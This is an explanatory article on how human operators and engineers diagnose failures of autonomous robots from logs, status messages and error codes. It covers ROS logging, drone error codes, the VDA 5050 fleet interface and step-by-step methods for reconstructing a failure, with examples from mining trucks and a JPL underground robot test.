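# Diagnosing robots from logs and error codes: the human workload of overseeing autonomous machines

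## What robots record and who has to read it

Delivery robots, warehouse vehicles, drones and driverless cars mostly work with nobody at the controls. People still supervise them, and when a machine stops or does something odd, a person has to work out why. The evidence is mostly text and sensor data that the machine's software stored in a form that suits the engineers who wrote that software. The person who needs the answer is often somebody else, such as a nurse with a robot blocking the corridor or a supervisor watching a screen in another country.

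In Arizona, a food-delivery robot the size of a shopping trolley stopped near a house where police were dealing with a weapons incident. Officers told it to leave, but it stayed until the operation ended, and they had to change their plan for entering the house. The delivery company then took it away by truck. The company said the robot had behaved as planned by stopping and waiting in safety while the police worked, according to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*, a Romanian news report. A deliberate wait looks like a breakdown to a bystander, so finding out which one happened takes the robot's internal record and someone who can read it.

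### What the software writes down

The Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework for robot software, is a convenient example because very different kinds of robots use it. A ROS robot runs many small programs called nodes. One might read the laser scanner while another estimates the robot's position and a third turns the wheels. Nodes exchange data by publishing messages to named channels called topics, and every node that subscribes to a topic receives its messages. The nodes also publish text messages about their own operation to one shared topic, `/rosout`, which *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) describes as a standardised view of the robot's internal processes.

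No one has an exact count of the robots that run ROS. Open Robotics does not track users and bases its yearly figures on server statistics. Its *2025 ROS Metrics Report* gives 984 million package downloads for 2025, up 85% on the year before, and about 1.3 million distinct internet addresses in October alone. Downloads don't measure the number of robots, since one developer can fetch the same package many times. Open Robotics also keeps a private list of 1,579 companies that use ROS. The often-quoted figure that 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained some ROS code is more doubtful. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana give it as an estimate for that year, with a total of over 915,000 machines, but both numbers appear in ABI Research's *The Rise of ROS* (2019), a market forecast published five years before those robots shipped.

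A log is the series of time-stamped messages that a robot's software writes about its own state and actions. In ROS 2, the current generation, each log message goes by default to the console (a text window), to a file on the robot's disk and to `/rosout`. ROS 2's *About Logging*, a page of the project's documentation, gives the default layout of a line:

`[{severity}] [{time}] [{name}]: {message}`

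The time is a count of seconds since the start of 1970, so a line from 22 December 2022 carries a number like 1671720414.395. The name is normally the node's, and the message is a sentence the programmer wrote in the code. On `/rosout`, each message also carries the source file, function and line number that produced it, as the data structure in Docs.rs' *ros2-client 0.8.2* shows. An engineer can open the file at that line, but an operator, the person who supervises robots during their work, usually doesn't have the source code.

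Log messages have five severity levels: DEBUG, INFO, WARN, ERROR and FATAL. The programmer picks the level, so projects need rules to keep the choice consistent. *Console logging*, a guideline for developers of the open-source self-driving software Autoware, uses one example to distinguish WARN from ERROR. When the node that plans the vehicle's path fails to improve it, the message is a WARN if the node can use the previous result and an ERROR if the failure leaves it with no path. FATAL is for failures that require the whole system to stop, such as a vehicle control unit that does not respond. INFO covers ordinary events like a change of state, and DEBUG covers details for developers, which the console hides by default.

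Each node also has a threshold, and messages below it never reach any of the three destinations. If nobody lowered the threshold before a failure, the detail that would have explained it may not exist. Switching off `/rosout` saves network bandwidth but leaves a remote observer without the log. By default, ROS 2 saves its log files every five seconds and immediately when an error occurs, so a robot that suddenly loses power can lose its last few seconds of warnings.

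Too much text is as much of a problem as too little. Autoware lists three groups who read the same messages: developers debugging code, vehicle operators who must act to avoid a risk, and analysts who review the recorded messages later. According to its guideline, people miss important messages on a crowded console, so developers should limit repeated ones to about one every five seconds. Without that limit, a check that runs ten times a second would write fifty identical lines in the same period.

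The guideline's example of a repeated line is "Waiting for current_pose_.", which a node writes when it has not yet received the vehicle's position. The line names the waiting node, but the fault probably lies in whichever node should have supplied the position, and that node may have written nothing.

Fleet operators rarely have time for this kind of reasoning, so many robots also publish short status messages, which ROS users call diagnostics. Millán (2024), in *Using ROS Diagnostics in Robotics Operations*, compares them to the lights on a car's dashboard. The four usual values are OK, WARN, ERROR (the system will not work as expected) and STALE (no update has arrived). The article appeared on the blog of Foxglove, a company that sells a display for such messages, but Autoware makes the same complaint about raw logs. One of the article's sample ERROR messages comes from a robot that has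 lost contact with the positioning satellites, which the operator can fix by moving the robot. The level describes how badly the software is affected, but it is a poor guide to how hard the fix will be or who can carry it out.

### Full recordings and their gaps

Logs and status messages are summaries. A full recording of a robot's run also includes the underlying sensor data and state changes. The standard recording tool in ROS is rosbag, which saves the messages from chosen topics so that engineers can play them back later. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) counts logging and playback among the most common ways of testing ROS robots.

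The weeding robot in *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025) has a separate node for each sensor. The motion sensor sends 200 readings a second, the wheel odometer ten and the satellite receiver five, and the messages from one trip go into a single file, except for the camera images. These take up so much space that the team stored them separately in a compressed video format, so anyone who wants to know what was in front of the robot when a wheel slipped must open two files and line them up.

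*The Robot Data Factory* (2026) gives a planning estimate of 38.4 megabytes per second for each robot that collects training data, or 3.32 terabytes a day, about half of it video. An ordinary delivery robot stores much less, but still far more than anyone reads from start to finish. Compressing the files can delay access to them. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an experiment on a spacecraft that sent its ROS 2 recording down to Earth. In ground tests, compressing a 5-gigabyte recording to about 4 gigabytes delayed the finished file by some ten minutes, so the team switched compression off while recording, as would an operator waiting to diagnose a stuck robot.

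Even a complete recording may not show what caused a fault. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) examines 51 recordings from a four-legged robot. In two of them, new data stopped arriving for 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. The robot may have stalled, the network may have dropped the data, or the recording computer may have frozen. The file format had no counter for received messages, so the recordings do not show which of these happened. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana also point out that some faults, such as blank camera images and invalid laser returns, may never produce an error message.

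### Four jobs that people confuse

A robot failure creates four separate jobs: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, recovering the robot so that it works again or is at least out of the way, and repairing the cause so that the failure doesn't recur.

| Job | Who usually does it | What that person can see |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | On-site staff, a passer-by, a remote operator or an automatic monitor | The robot's behaviour, or a status message |
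| Diagnosing | An operator for familiar faults, an engineer for the rest | Status messages, camera views and recent logs; for the engineer, also full recordings and source code |
| Recovering | On-site staff or a remote operator | The surroundings, directly or through the robot's cameras |
| Repairing | An engineer or maintenance technician | The hardware, the recordings and the source code |

Bystanders need no training to notice a robot problem, but they may not be able to see its cause. On 31 August 2026 a woman out running in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots from the company Coco blocking the sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that Coco later blamed a deployment error that made several robots change route at the same moment as they left their station. This points to the launch as a whole rather than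 a fault in any single robot, but does not identify what went wrong with the launch. Often the public learns even less. Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two robots that stopped beside emergency crews in Hollywood. One backed away after half a minute and the other stayed for about three minutes, and the reporter could not establish why.

People can correct a robot's mistake without diagnosing its cause. Shelf-stocking robots work in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in Tokyo, and staff in Manila watch them around the clock. When a robot dropped a can, a worker would put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to help recover it, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. The worker can do this without finding out why the gripper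 let go, so if the gripper is wearing out, it may keep dropping cans.

*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals, where a skilled technician is not always present. The people near the robot cannot interpret its data, so a technician may have to diagnose faults remotely. The team used a "black box", a separate recorder like an aircraft's with its own power supply, and small monitoring programs that check each component in more than one way. For a laser scanner, one check tests whether the robot's computer recognises the device, and another tests whether measurements are arriving. If the scanner passes only the first, a remote technician knows that it is connected but no measurements are arriving, which narrows the search for the fault.

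At ABB Robotics, a maker of industrial robots, service engineers handle customers' problems first and send those they cannot solve to the product development team as tickets. For *Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models* (Herrmann, Mandakath Gopinath and colleagues, 2024), researchers collected more than 12,000 of these tickets from a decade and kept 2,585. Each came with three log files, two of which often ran to tens of thousands of lines. The main error log held only numbers, which the researchers had to translate with a lookup table. Even the resolved tickets generally did not state the root cause, the earliest fault whose removal would have prevented the failure.

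The researchers then asked ten of the company's experts to diagnose a sample of these tickets, using their usual tools and the full history of each case. Across 53 answers, the experts were highly confident in 32% and moderately confident in 58%. The tickets cover only faults that the service engineers could not solve, so the figures exaggerate the difficulty of an ordinary fault. They still show that even experts with complete data are often less than certain.

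### Supervisory control and the work it leaves

Engineers call the arrangement behind all these cases supervisory control. A person sets goals and limits, the machine carries out the task using its own sensors, and the person steps in when needed. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) compares the person's role to that of a supervisor with a human subordinate. The role includes planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, diagnosing failures, taking over and learning from what happened. In Sheridan's last stage of development, one person supervises several machines at once.

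Nickerson and Skiena (2005) observed in *Attention and Communication* that a remotely controlled vehicle with its own full-time operator saves little or no money over one with a driver inside. Savings come when one person oversees several vehicles, which works only if each rarely needs help. According to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, about 60 workers in the Manila operation step in roughly 4% of the time.

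That small share is skewed toward the cases that are hardest to automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why before mobile robots were common. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". Every improvement to the software removes the easiest remaining cases, so the ones that reach a person are increasingly unusual, such as the fallen can, the police cordon and the silent scanner.

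Bainbridge also noted that even a highly motivated observer cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to detect problems. She argued that diagnosis suffers too, because an operator called in by an alarm has to act on minimal information, whereas operators who ran industrial plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The knowledge needed for diagnosis also fades without use, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training.

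Bainbridge's evidence came from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Unlike an aircraft, a robot can usually just stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive, and a delivery robot on an empty pavement meets both conditions. Neither condition held for the people around the robot that stopped in the middle of a police operation, and someone else had to deal with the problem.

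Anyone who puts such machines to work must answer three questions. What does it take to get from an error code, a short number or label for a fault the designers foresaw, to a cause that someone can act on? How does the work grow with the fleet, and at what point does it limit the fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working at once? And what reduces the work: better alerts, robots whose failures are easier to recognize, or language models that read the logs first?

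## Looking up an error code

An error code is short, so a robot can send it over a poor connection and software can count, sort and translate it. The person who receives it needs a table to turn it back into words, and often has to investigate further after that.

### Reading a code on a drone

ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and small ground vehicles, records each error as a pair of numbers. The operator opens the flight log after landing. Each row starts with a label for the type of message, and the instructions in ArduPilot's *Diagnosing some common problems using Logs* are to filter that first column for "ERR". Every remaining row has a subsystem number, for the part of the autopilot that raised the error, and an error code, for what happened there. A few rows of the table show how the two work together:

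| Subsystem | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (radio) | 2 | Late frame: no data from the receiver for two seconds |
| 2 (radio) | 0 | Errors resolved |
| 11 (GPS) | 2 | GPS glitch |
| 12 (crash check) | 2 | Loss of control |
| 16 (position check) | 2 | Position estimate is bad |
| 24 (change of position estimator) | 0 | The first estimator has taken over |

An error code's meaning depends on its subsystem number. Code 2 can mean a brief radio dropout in one subsystem and a falling drone in another. A reader who swaps the two numbers will mistake 16/2 (subsystem 16, code 2), which is a bad position estimate, for a radio fault.

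A drone that loses its radio data for a few seconds logs two ERR rows, 2/2 for the loss and then 2/0 for the recovery. Without the table, they look like two errors, and the more recent one seems more urgent. A zero in the second position doesn't always mean that a problem is over. In subsystem 24, it only identifies which of two position estimators the drone is using.

These rows can also explain why a drone seems broken. When pilots complain that a copter stopped responding to them, the reason is often a failsafe, an automatic reaction to a problem such as a low battery or a lost radio link. Most failsafes have their own subsystem number, with an error code of 1 for triggered and 0 for resolved.

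### Four steps from code to cause

1. Find the table that matches the robot's software version. A user of PX4, another open-source drone autopilot, kept seeing "Unknown event with ID 33070083" in flight logs, mostly around the time of a crash. A PX4 developer explained in the forum thread *What's the meaning of "[Unknown event with ID ______]" in the flight logs?* that the log viewer was using the newest table while the drone ran an older version. A different viewer translated the event as "Pilot took over position control using sticks". PX4's *events interface*, a documentation page, describes a remedy: developers can compile the table into the drone's own software, so that the ground station fetches the right one. ArduPilot keeps its list in the source file `AP_Logger.h`, and the safest copy is the one from the version on the drone. Old codes do disappear. virgodave61 (2016), in *What are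 these errors, GPS-2 and Failsafe GPS-1*, asked the ArduPilot forum how to look up two codes, and today's table has no GPS failsafe at all.

2. See whether the condition is still active. In an ArduPilot log, this means looking further down for the same subsystem with the code for "resolved". A fault that cleared itself may still need a repair, but the robot probably doesn't need rescuing.

3. Read what came just before. The PX4 pilot may have grabbed the sticks because the drone was already misbehaving, in which case the reason lies earlier in the log. Reconstructing a full timeline takes sensor data as well, but the preceding few entries cost almost nothing to read. Sometimes there is no code to start from: after a power failure in flight, an ArduPilot log usually just ends with the drone still in the air.

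4. Decide whether the code names a cause or a symptom. A useful test is whether repairing the thing it names would stop the fault from coming back. ArduPilot's code for a compass that failed to start comes with the note "probably a hardware issue", so there is a part to inspect. The late-frame code only records that data did not arrive.

### Why codes mislead

The late-frame code has many possible causes. In *Radio Failsafe Late Frame and Scary Loiter*, a thread on the ArduPilot forum, the owner of a large drone got the code on the first flight after an overhaul. The drone's lights had started flashing without a command just beforehand, but the log showed no other trouble with the receiver. Other members suggested bad wiring, the receiver's hardware or software, and the flight controller. The owner found and repaired scraped insulation on an antenna lead, but had another radio failsafe on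 the next outing. The owner then suspected the antenna connection itself and reattached everything. The thread doesn't record whether that fixed the problem.

Two other owners had the same code. One swapped the receiver and did not see it again. The other had it on several drones and suspected, without proof, that an update to their radio equipment had caused it. The code's definition was also uncertain, because one member put the time limit at 500 milliseconds and ArduPilot's table puts it at two seconds.

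Conversely, one cause can set off many codes. Bad satellite data can produce a GPS glitch (11/2), then a bad position estimate (16/2), then a failsafe (17/1), and then a refusal to enter a flight mode that depends on knowing the position (subsystem 10). An operator who treats these as four faults investigates the same problem four times. The earliest code is the most likely to point to the cause, but it isn't conclusive, because a code appears when a reading crosses a limit and the trouble may have started well before that.

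Experience with one maker's codes doesn't carry over to another's. Skybrush's *Error codes*, the list for a system that flies groups of drones, builds the severity into the number. Dividing any code below 256 by 64 and dropping the remainder gives 0 for information, 1 for a warning, 2 for an error and 3 for a fatal error, so code 200 is fatal. ArduPilot's numbers have no such order. Its 12/1 is a crash into the ground, and 20/1 informs the pilot of another aircraft. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, puts a C before each number in its *Error Codes Directory*, where C46 is "Loose gearbox or bad encoder mounting". The encoder is the sensor that measures a joint's angle, so a technician who looks up the code correctly still has to choose between two different repairs.

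Designers can also only assign codes to situations they foresaw. Around 2019, the Singapore company Cognicept employed 14 remote operators to help robots out of trouble, including 60 Savioke hotel delivery robots. According to Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, one of the Savioke robots began sending what Cognicept's chief executive, Michael Sayre, called "strange error codes". Staff checked the video and saw that a drunken wedding guest had taken the robot in the lift to his room and was showing it to his friends. The operator could not steer the robot out of the situation, so they told the hotel staff where to collect it.

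Sayre did not list the codes, but a robot in a stranger's bedroom could easily lose its position or fail to find a route, which he described as common failures. Each code may have been accurate, but an operator who relied on the codes alone might have reset the robot's position estimate, a normal remedy, without getting the robot out of the bedroom.

### A shared format for mixed fleets

Incompatible codes are a bigger nuisance in a warehouse that runs robots from several makers. VDA 5050, a voluntary specification from Germany's car and engineering industry associations, defines the messages between such robots and the fleet control, the central software that gives them orders. Under version 3.0.0, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), each robot sends its state whenever something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The message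 lists all the robot's active errors, and an empty list means there are none.

An error in that list has a type, which is a readable label such as `NODE_UNREACHABLE`, and a level. The robot can add references, for example to the order it was carrying out or the point on the route where it failed. It can also add a description and a hint about how to fix the problem, in several languages. The four levels depend on what the robot can still do:

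| Level | Can continue its current order | Can take a new order | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARNING | Yes | Yes | No immediate attention | Dirty laser scanner |
| URGENT | Yes | Yes | Immediate attention | Low battery |
| CRITICAL | No | Yes | Immediate attention | The object to pick up is not there |
| FATAL | No | No | A person's intervention | The robot has lost its position |

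This is more useful than a bare number because a dispatcher can tell from the level alone whether to send the robot elsewhere or send a person to the robot. But VDA (2024) had only WARNING and FATAL, and its example of a FATAL error was a contaminated laser scanner. In the 2026 edition, a dirty scanner is the example of a WARNING. A site with robots on both versions could therefore get a WARNING from one robot and a FATAL error from another for the same problem.

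The 2026 edition has a table of 22 predefined error types, most of them for orders, maps and zones that the robot cannot accept or use. None is for a failed motor, a low battery or a dirty scanner, so makers have to add their own labels for those.

How long an error stays on the list also matters. A robot that has lost its position reports the error until it finds its position again. One that cannot reach a point on its route reports `NODE_UNREACHABLE` until it accepts a new order, and it must not try again in the meantime. If a pallet blocked the route, the error remains after someone moves it, so the operator needs a camera or a colleague on the floor to learn that the route is clear.

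### Which warnings should become faults

Many ROS packages have never published a status level, so their only trace of a problem is a line in the log. In May 2026 the developers of ros2_medkit, an open-source tool that collects faults from ROS 2 robots, asked other developers which of those lines should become structured faults. These are records with a fixed code and fixed fields that software can search. In their thread, *What patterns of logs or warnings should an automated bridge promote...*, they wrote that building fault codes into a program from the beginning works best, but that nobody is going to convert years of old error messages. They proposed a bridge that watches `/rosout` and promotes selected lines to faults automatically.

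They asked for specific examples, and none of the replies gave one. The most useful reply came from a developer who wanted the robot to publish the reason along with any degraded status, so that an operator could read it immediately on a remote control. A proposal to add this to ROS's standard diagnostics had been open for a year.

The bridge, documented in ROS Index's *ros2_medkit_log_bridge*, turns WARN, ERROR and FATAL log lines into faults, gives each a stable code and attributes it to the node that wrote the line. Users can exclude nodes, and by default the bridge forwards the same code at most once every five seconds. It is easy to install, but it depends on the original programmers having chosen the right severity. Even if a programmer had logged Autoware's "Waiting for current_pose_." as a warning, the bridge would attribute the fault to the waiting node, not the node that was not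 sending the pose. Noise is also a risk. In *How is my robot?*, a talk to ROS developers, Henkel (2024) warned that people who get used to seeing error messages stop recognising the critical ones.

*Why we did not extend /diagnostics?* (ros2_medkit, September 2026) explains what a fault record adds to a status. ROS's standard tool keeps only the latest status for each component, so a fault that starts and stops overnight is lost by morning unless someone was recording. A fault record keeps the times the fault first and last occurred, how many times it occurred, and its current state. The state becomes CONFIRMED after enough failed checks, HEALED after enough passes if that option is on, and CLEARED when a person acknowledges the fault. On confirmation, the software saves a snapshot of the robot's data, much as a car stores its engine speed with a fault code. It can also save a recording from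 five seconds before confirmation to one second after. This does much of the second and third steps of a lookup in advance.

By default a single failed check confirms a fault, but a team can require several. In a demonstration from February 2026, *Your Robot's Fault Log Is a Haystack*, ten faults fire at once. With a stricter threshold, nine of them stay pending and only the overheating motor is confirmed. The developers devised the example, so it shows how the threshold works but is not evidence from a working fleet. Faults at the highest severity skip the threshold, since waiting for repeats could be dangerous.

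A developer who maintains position-tracking software replied in the September thread with a harder problem. Three times that year, the software had been badly wrong while every status was OK. In one case it discarded all of its good satellite fixes. On another robot, the motion sensor and wheels indicated opposite turning directions for months because the sensor's sign was inverted. People blamed the wheels twice before anyone checked the sensor. None of these failures had an error code for a bridge to promote.

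The maintainer then wrote a check that compares the sensor with the wheels. The original version required three seconds of unbroken disagreement. It never fired, even on a log with the sign deliberately inverted, because a person was driving the robot and kept correcting its course. The longest continuous turn in a real log lasted 0.9 seconds. The replacement counts individual samples and raises a fault once it has 200 of them and 80% disagree. On the same log, the sensor and wheels disagreed in 6% of samples with the correct sign and 80% with the inverted sign, so the threshold leaves a wide margin against false alarms but very little against missing the fault.

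The same maintainer objected to the tool treating a missing update as a CRITICAL fault, because outdoor robots routinely lose their satellite signal. The ros2_medkit developers agreed to make the severity adjustable. They also proposed letting a check return "not evaluated", with a reason, as well as pass or fail, so that a check that could not run would never appear as healthy.

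## Reconstructing a failure from raw logs

When a failure leaves no error code, or only a code for a symptom, someone has to work out from the recording what happened and in what order. Most of this work takes place after the run. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that supervising a live robot is stressful and takes a lot of attention, so it is easier to save everything and study it later. It recommends saving the sensor data, the robot's behaviour state and settings, the controller's variables and the position of every joint over time.

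### What the investigator starts with

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the tickets and recordings that reach the software team at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless mining trucks for customers in Europe. A typical ticket gives a visible symptom, such as a truck that stopped unexpectedly or refused to change state, but nothing about what came before, and there is no driver to ask. People often write the ticket in the field after the truck has stopped, so its timestamp can be several minutes later than the start of the fault. The recording covers the whole truck, and a few minutes of driving can fill gigabytes.

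Some tickets also include the reporter's theory. Experienced operators sometimes notice problems that are not obvious in the logs, but their guesses can send an investigation in the wrong direction. In one case, a truck with a reduced speed limit stopped at a ramp edge that stood in for a forbidden drop-off, but on some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis, a margin that keeps a system from switching back and forth around a threshold. Hysteresis was missing, but from the component that switched the search for undrivable ground on and off. The truck ran this search only below a certain speed, so when it briefly exceeded the limit, the search switched off and the truck did not detect the edge.

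In another case, a trailer was tilting on a ramp with its dump body raised when a roll-angle check stopped the mission. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping at the same tilt. The person who reported the failure suspected the unloading spot chosen for the test, but the fault was in the restarted task. It created a new roll-angle check that reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out, and the truck finished dumping before then.

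Both tickets contained a wrong explanation as well as the observation that led to the cause, the overspeed in one and the restart in the other. It helps to list a ticket's observations and explanations separately before opening the recording.

### Seven steps from a report to a cause

Seegers and colleagues built most of these steps into a workflow for language models, but an engineer can also follow them by hand with a log viewer.

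1. Correct the reported time. Start from the time on the ticket and search, mostly backwards, for an event that matches the symptom, such as the speed falling to zero. The aim is a window of a few seconds. If the gap is a whole number of hours, the likely reason is a time zone, because ROS counts seconds in universal time and people usually write tickets in local time. The difficulty is that a robot may have stopped several times for good reasons, and "stopped unexpectedly" could describe any of them.

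2. Align the clocks. A recording can contain two kinds of time: when a sensor took a measurement and when the message arrived. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) has the example of a radar reading taken at 1.000 seconds that arrives at 1.030 seconds. If the investigator sorts by arrival, anything the robot did in those 30 milliseconds appears to come before the reading, which can reverse cause and effect. The hospital robots' black box that Mitrevski and colleagues built uses a message's own time if it has one and the recorder's local time if it doesn't, so a single column can mix the two kinds.

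A robot's sensors may also have separate clocks. *The Rosario Dataset v2* aligns the sensors on a weeding robot by finding where each one's data shows the robot starting to move after standing still. It then shifts the other sensors' data to match the motion sensor, which has the finest timing. This corrects a constant offset, but only to within the gap between readings, about a tenth of a second for a wheel odometer that reports ten times a second. It does not correct a clock that drifts during the run.

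*Boxi* (2025) gives the position error caused by a timing error as e = v · Δt, where v is the robot's speed and Δt is the time error. At one metre per second, an error of a tenth of a second puts the robot 10 centimetres from its true position. Turning adds to the error. At 200 degrees per second, an error of one millisecond shifts the recorded position of an object 25 metres away by about 8.7 centimetres. A badly aligned recording can therefore show an obstacle in the robot's path that was really beside the path.

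Clock errors can also hide evidence. *ClusterRCA* (2025) describes a machine in a large computing cluster whose clock runs behind the others. The machine's record of the failure is stamped too early and falls outside the period the investigator extracted, so it goes unread. An investigator working on a robot can avoid this by extracting logs from a longer period than the failure seems to need.

3. Find the last normal moment and the first abnormal one. The fault began somewhere between them. The earliest alarm is a poor guide, because an alarm may mean that the robot is working properly. In the trailer test, the earliest alarm was the roll-angle check stopping the mission, as it should have. The first abnormal moment came after the restart, when the new check reported a safe angle for a trailer that was still tilted. Other alarms mean nothing at all. Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues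 (2024), in *ROBUST*, a collection of 221 bugs from ROS software, describe a program that dealt correctly with an internal problem but logged it as an error, which convinced users that something was wrong.

Sometimes nobody can say when a fault began. *DiMuRe* (2026), a study of how robots recover from failures during a task, could independently label a time window for the first fault in only 161 of 801 logged runs. The robot had started a recovery procedure in 271 runs, so at least 110 of those had no labelled window, although some may have been false alarms. Where the start of a fault was uncertain, the study counted a diagnosis only if it came after the latest possible start or if neighbouring records showed that it followed the fault. An investigator can likewise record a range of times instead of a single one.

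4. List every subsystem's state at both moments. For a truck, this means at least position tracking, obstacle detection, planning, control, health monitoring and the current mission. The entries that differ between the two moments are the leads. Subsystems report at different rates, so the state at a given moment is really the last report before it, and the list should include the age of that report.

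A subsystem can also report success when the task has failed. *DeepInsight II* (2026) describes a test in which a robot's navigation module and the module that took over from it both reported success, but the task failed at the handover. The robot's position estimate had drifted by 10 to 20 centimetres, which used up at least half of the 20-centimetre margin that the next movement relied on. The list therefore needs an entry for each condition that one subsystem must leave in place for another.

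5. Build the event chain, a short timeline of the messages and state changes that led to the failure. Each entry needs a time, a pointer to its place in the recording, and a note of whether it is a measurement or the investigator's inference. Without the times, the chain for the trailer is:

   - The trailer tilts on the ramp with the dump body up.
   - The roll-angle check stops the mission.
   - The truck restarts on a remote command, with the tilt unchanged.
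   - The restarted task creates a new check, which reports a safe angle.
   - The truck finishes dumping before the new check's timer runs out.

The report of a safe angle is the easiest entry to miss because it looks like good news. The hard part of this step is deciding what to leave out. A long chain buries the important entry, but shortening it may remove that entry, so marking routine warnings as routine is safer than deleting them.

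6. Write down several hypotheses before testing any of them. Each should name a fault, explain how it led to the symptom and predict something else that the recording should contain. The reporter's theory goes on the list with the rest. The difficulty is that the first explanation that fits is tempting, as the wheels were on the robot with the inverted motion sensor.

7. Look for evidence that would rule each hypothesis out. Supporting evidence is easy to find, since several explanations usually fit the same symptoms. Physics and timing can eliminate some of them. A parked van cannot have set off the brakes if it was outside the sensors' view, and a message cannot have triggered an action that came before it. It also helps to ask where the fault could have appeared but didn't, for example on another robot with the same software and the same route. A missing log line is weak evidence, because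 the node's severity threshold may have blocked it or the recording may have a gap.

### Five minutes of an underground test

In *Robotic Journaling*, Ho, Morrell and colleagues (2025) turned a set of field logs into plain English. The logs came from a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that had entered the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research agency's competition for robots that explore underground spaces. The team filled 536 pages over 151 days of field tests in mines, caves and subway tunnels. The researchers wanted to study trust between people and robots, but the pandemic kept them away from the tests, so they relied on the logs.

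The logs mix messages from the robots, operators' commands, and notes about slow or faulty displays. They average only about 3.5 pages a day, far less than a fleet's software writes, so they must already be a selection. The source of an entry is not always clear. In the study's sample table, a warning about a wheeled Husky robot is labeled with an operator's name, and a note about a failed attempt to reset it is labeled with the robot's, so the two labels appear to be swapped.

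Technical terms varied between operators, so the researchers could not look them up. They held several workshops and interviews with JPL's operators and engineers, and wrote a codebook with them. In it, "LO front end" is the program that estimates a robot's position from laser scans. Another entry described a robot that kept going after its "mission bpmn" had stopped. BPMN stands for Business Process Modeling Notation, a way of laying out a task as a flow chart.

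The researchers first translated the logs line by line. For example, they translated one entry to say that the Husky's localisation system had needed more than 20 seconds to reset its map, which delayed its tracking of movement. These translations were accurate but stilted, so the researchers began combining several entries into paragraphs about what the events meant for the team. The narratives fill 228 pages. Ho and colleagues do not report how many hours this took or how closely different narrators agreed, but they acknowledge that manual translation is hard to scale up and keep consistent.

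One fragment appears in both forms. Spot1 is a four-legged robot. RViz is the program that displays the robots' data, and its interactive markers are objects that an operator can click or drag. Frontiers are the edges of the explored area. In loop closure, mapping software recognises a place that a robot has visited before and uses it to correct the map. LampPGO is part of the team's mapping system and, judging by its name, calculates that correction.

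| Time | Log | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 14:15 | Spot1's map is messy, perhaps because of the laser scanner's calibration | Kept |
| 14:17 | Husky1 sets off and moves to the right | Kept |
| 14:18 | Pictures of the objects to be found are too bright, and image enhancement makes them hard to use | Kept |
| 14:19 | RViz freezes and does not respond; notes on interactive markers, too many frontiers and possibly high processor use | Kept, but joined into one explanation |
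| 14:19 | Loop closure is using a lot of the processor | Missing |
| 14:19 | LampPGO has crashed on the base station | Missing |
| 14:20 | Nobody can operate RViz | Missing |

The narrative leaves out the crash, which is the most serious event in the fragment, the load from loop closure, and the fact that the display still did not work a minute later. It also presents disabling the markers as the fix for the frozen display, although the log contains only a bare note about disabling them. Someone who read only the narrative would probably blame RViz and never look at the mapping program.

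Omitting the crash may not matter much for a study of trust, but the crash is probably the best lead for diagnosis. One fragment is not enough to tell how often the narratives left something out. Printing the original log entry and its time beside each sentence would have kept the crash visible.

The log itself does not settle why the display froze. At least five explanations fit:

| Possible cause | How it would lead to the freeze | What would count against it |
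|---|---|---|
| Loop closure overloaded the base station | RViz and LampPGO competed for the same processor | Spare processor capacity just before the freeze |
| RViz had too much to draw | Thousands of frontiers and markers slowed it down | RViz staying frozen with the markers and frontiers switched off |
| LampPGO crashed because of its own bug | RViz was waiting for data from the crashed program | The freeze starting before the crash |
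| Spot1's scanner was badly calibrated | A distorted map produced false frontiers and extra loop closures | The same load when engineers replay the run without Spot1's scans |
| Husky1 added too much data | The load rose after it set off at 14:17 | The same load before 14:17 |

An investigator could settle most of this with the processor and memory use of each program on the base station, the exact second of the crash, and the name of the computer that ran RViz. If RViz ran on a different computer, an overloaded base station could not have slowed it directly. The 14:19 entries all have the same timestamp, so the fragment does not show whether the freeze or the crash came first. The 14:20 entry is slight evidence that the markers were not the only cause, but only if someone had really switched them off by then.

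The causes may also have combined, with bad calibration producing the heavy load and the load crashing LampPGO. The calibration would then be the root cause, and restarting LampPGO would restore the map only until the next overload.

### What the logs leave out

Several programs were involved in those five minutes, and bug reports from ROS projects suggest that this is common. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 1,402 closed bugs in ten projects and found that 364 (26%) were faults in the way components work together. The true share may be higher, because they searched by keyword and dropped any bug without a clear description or a fix.

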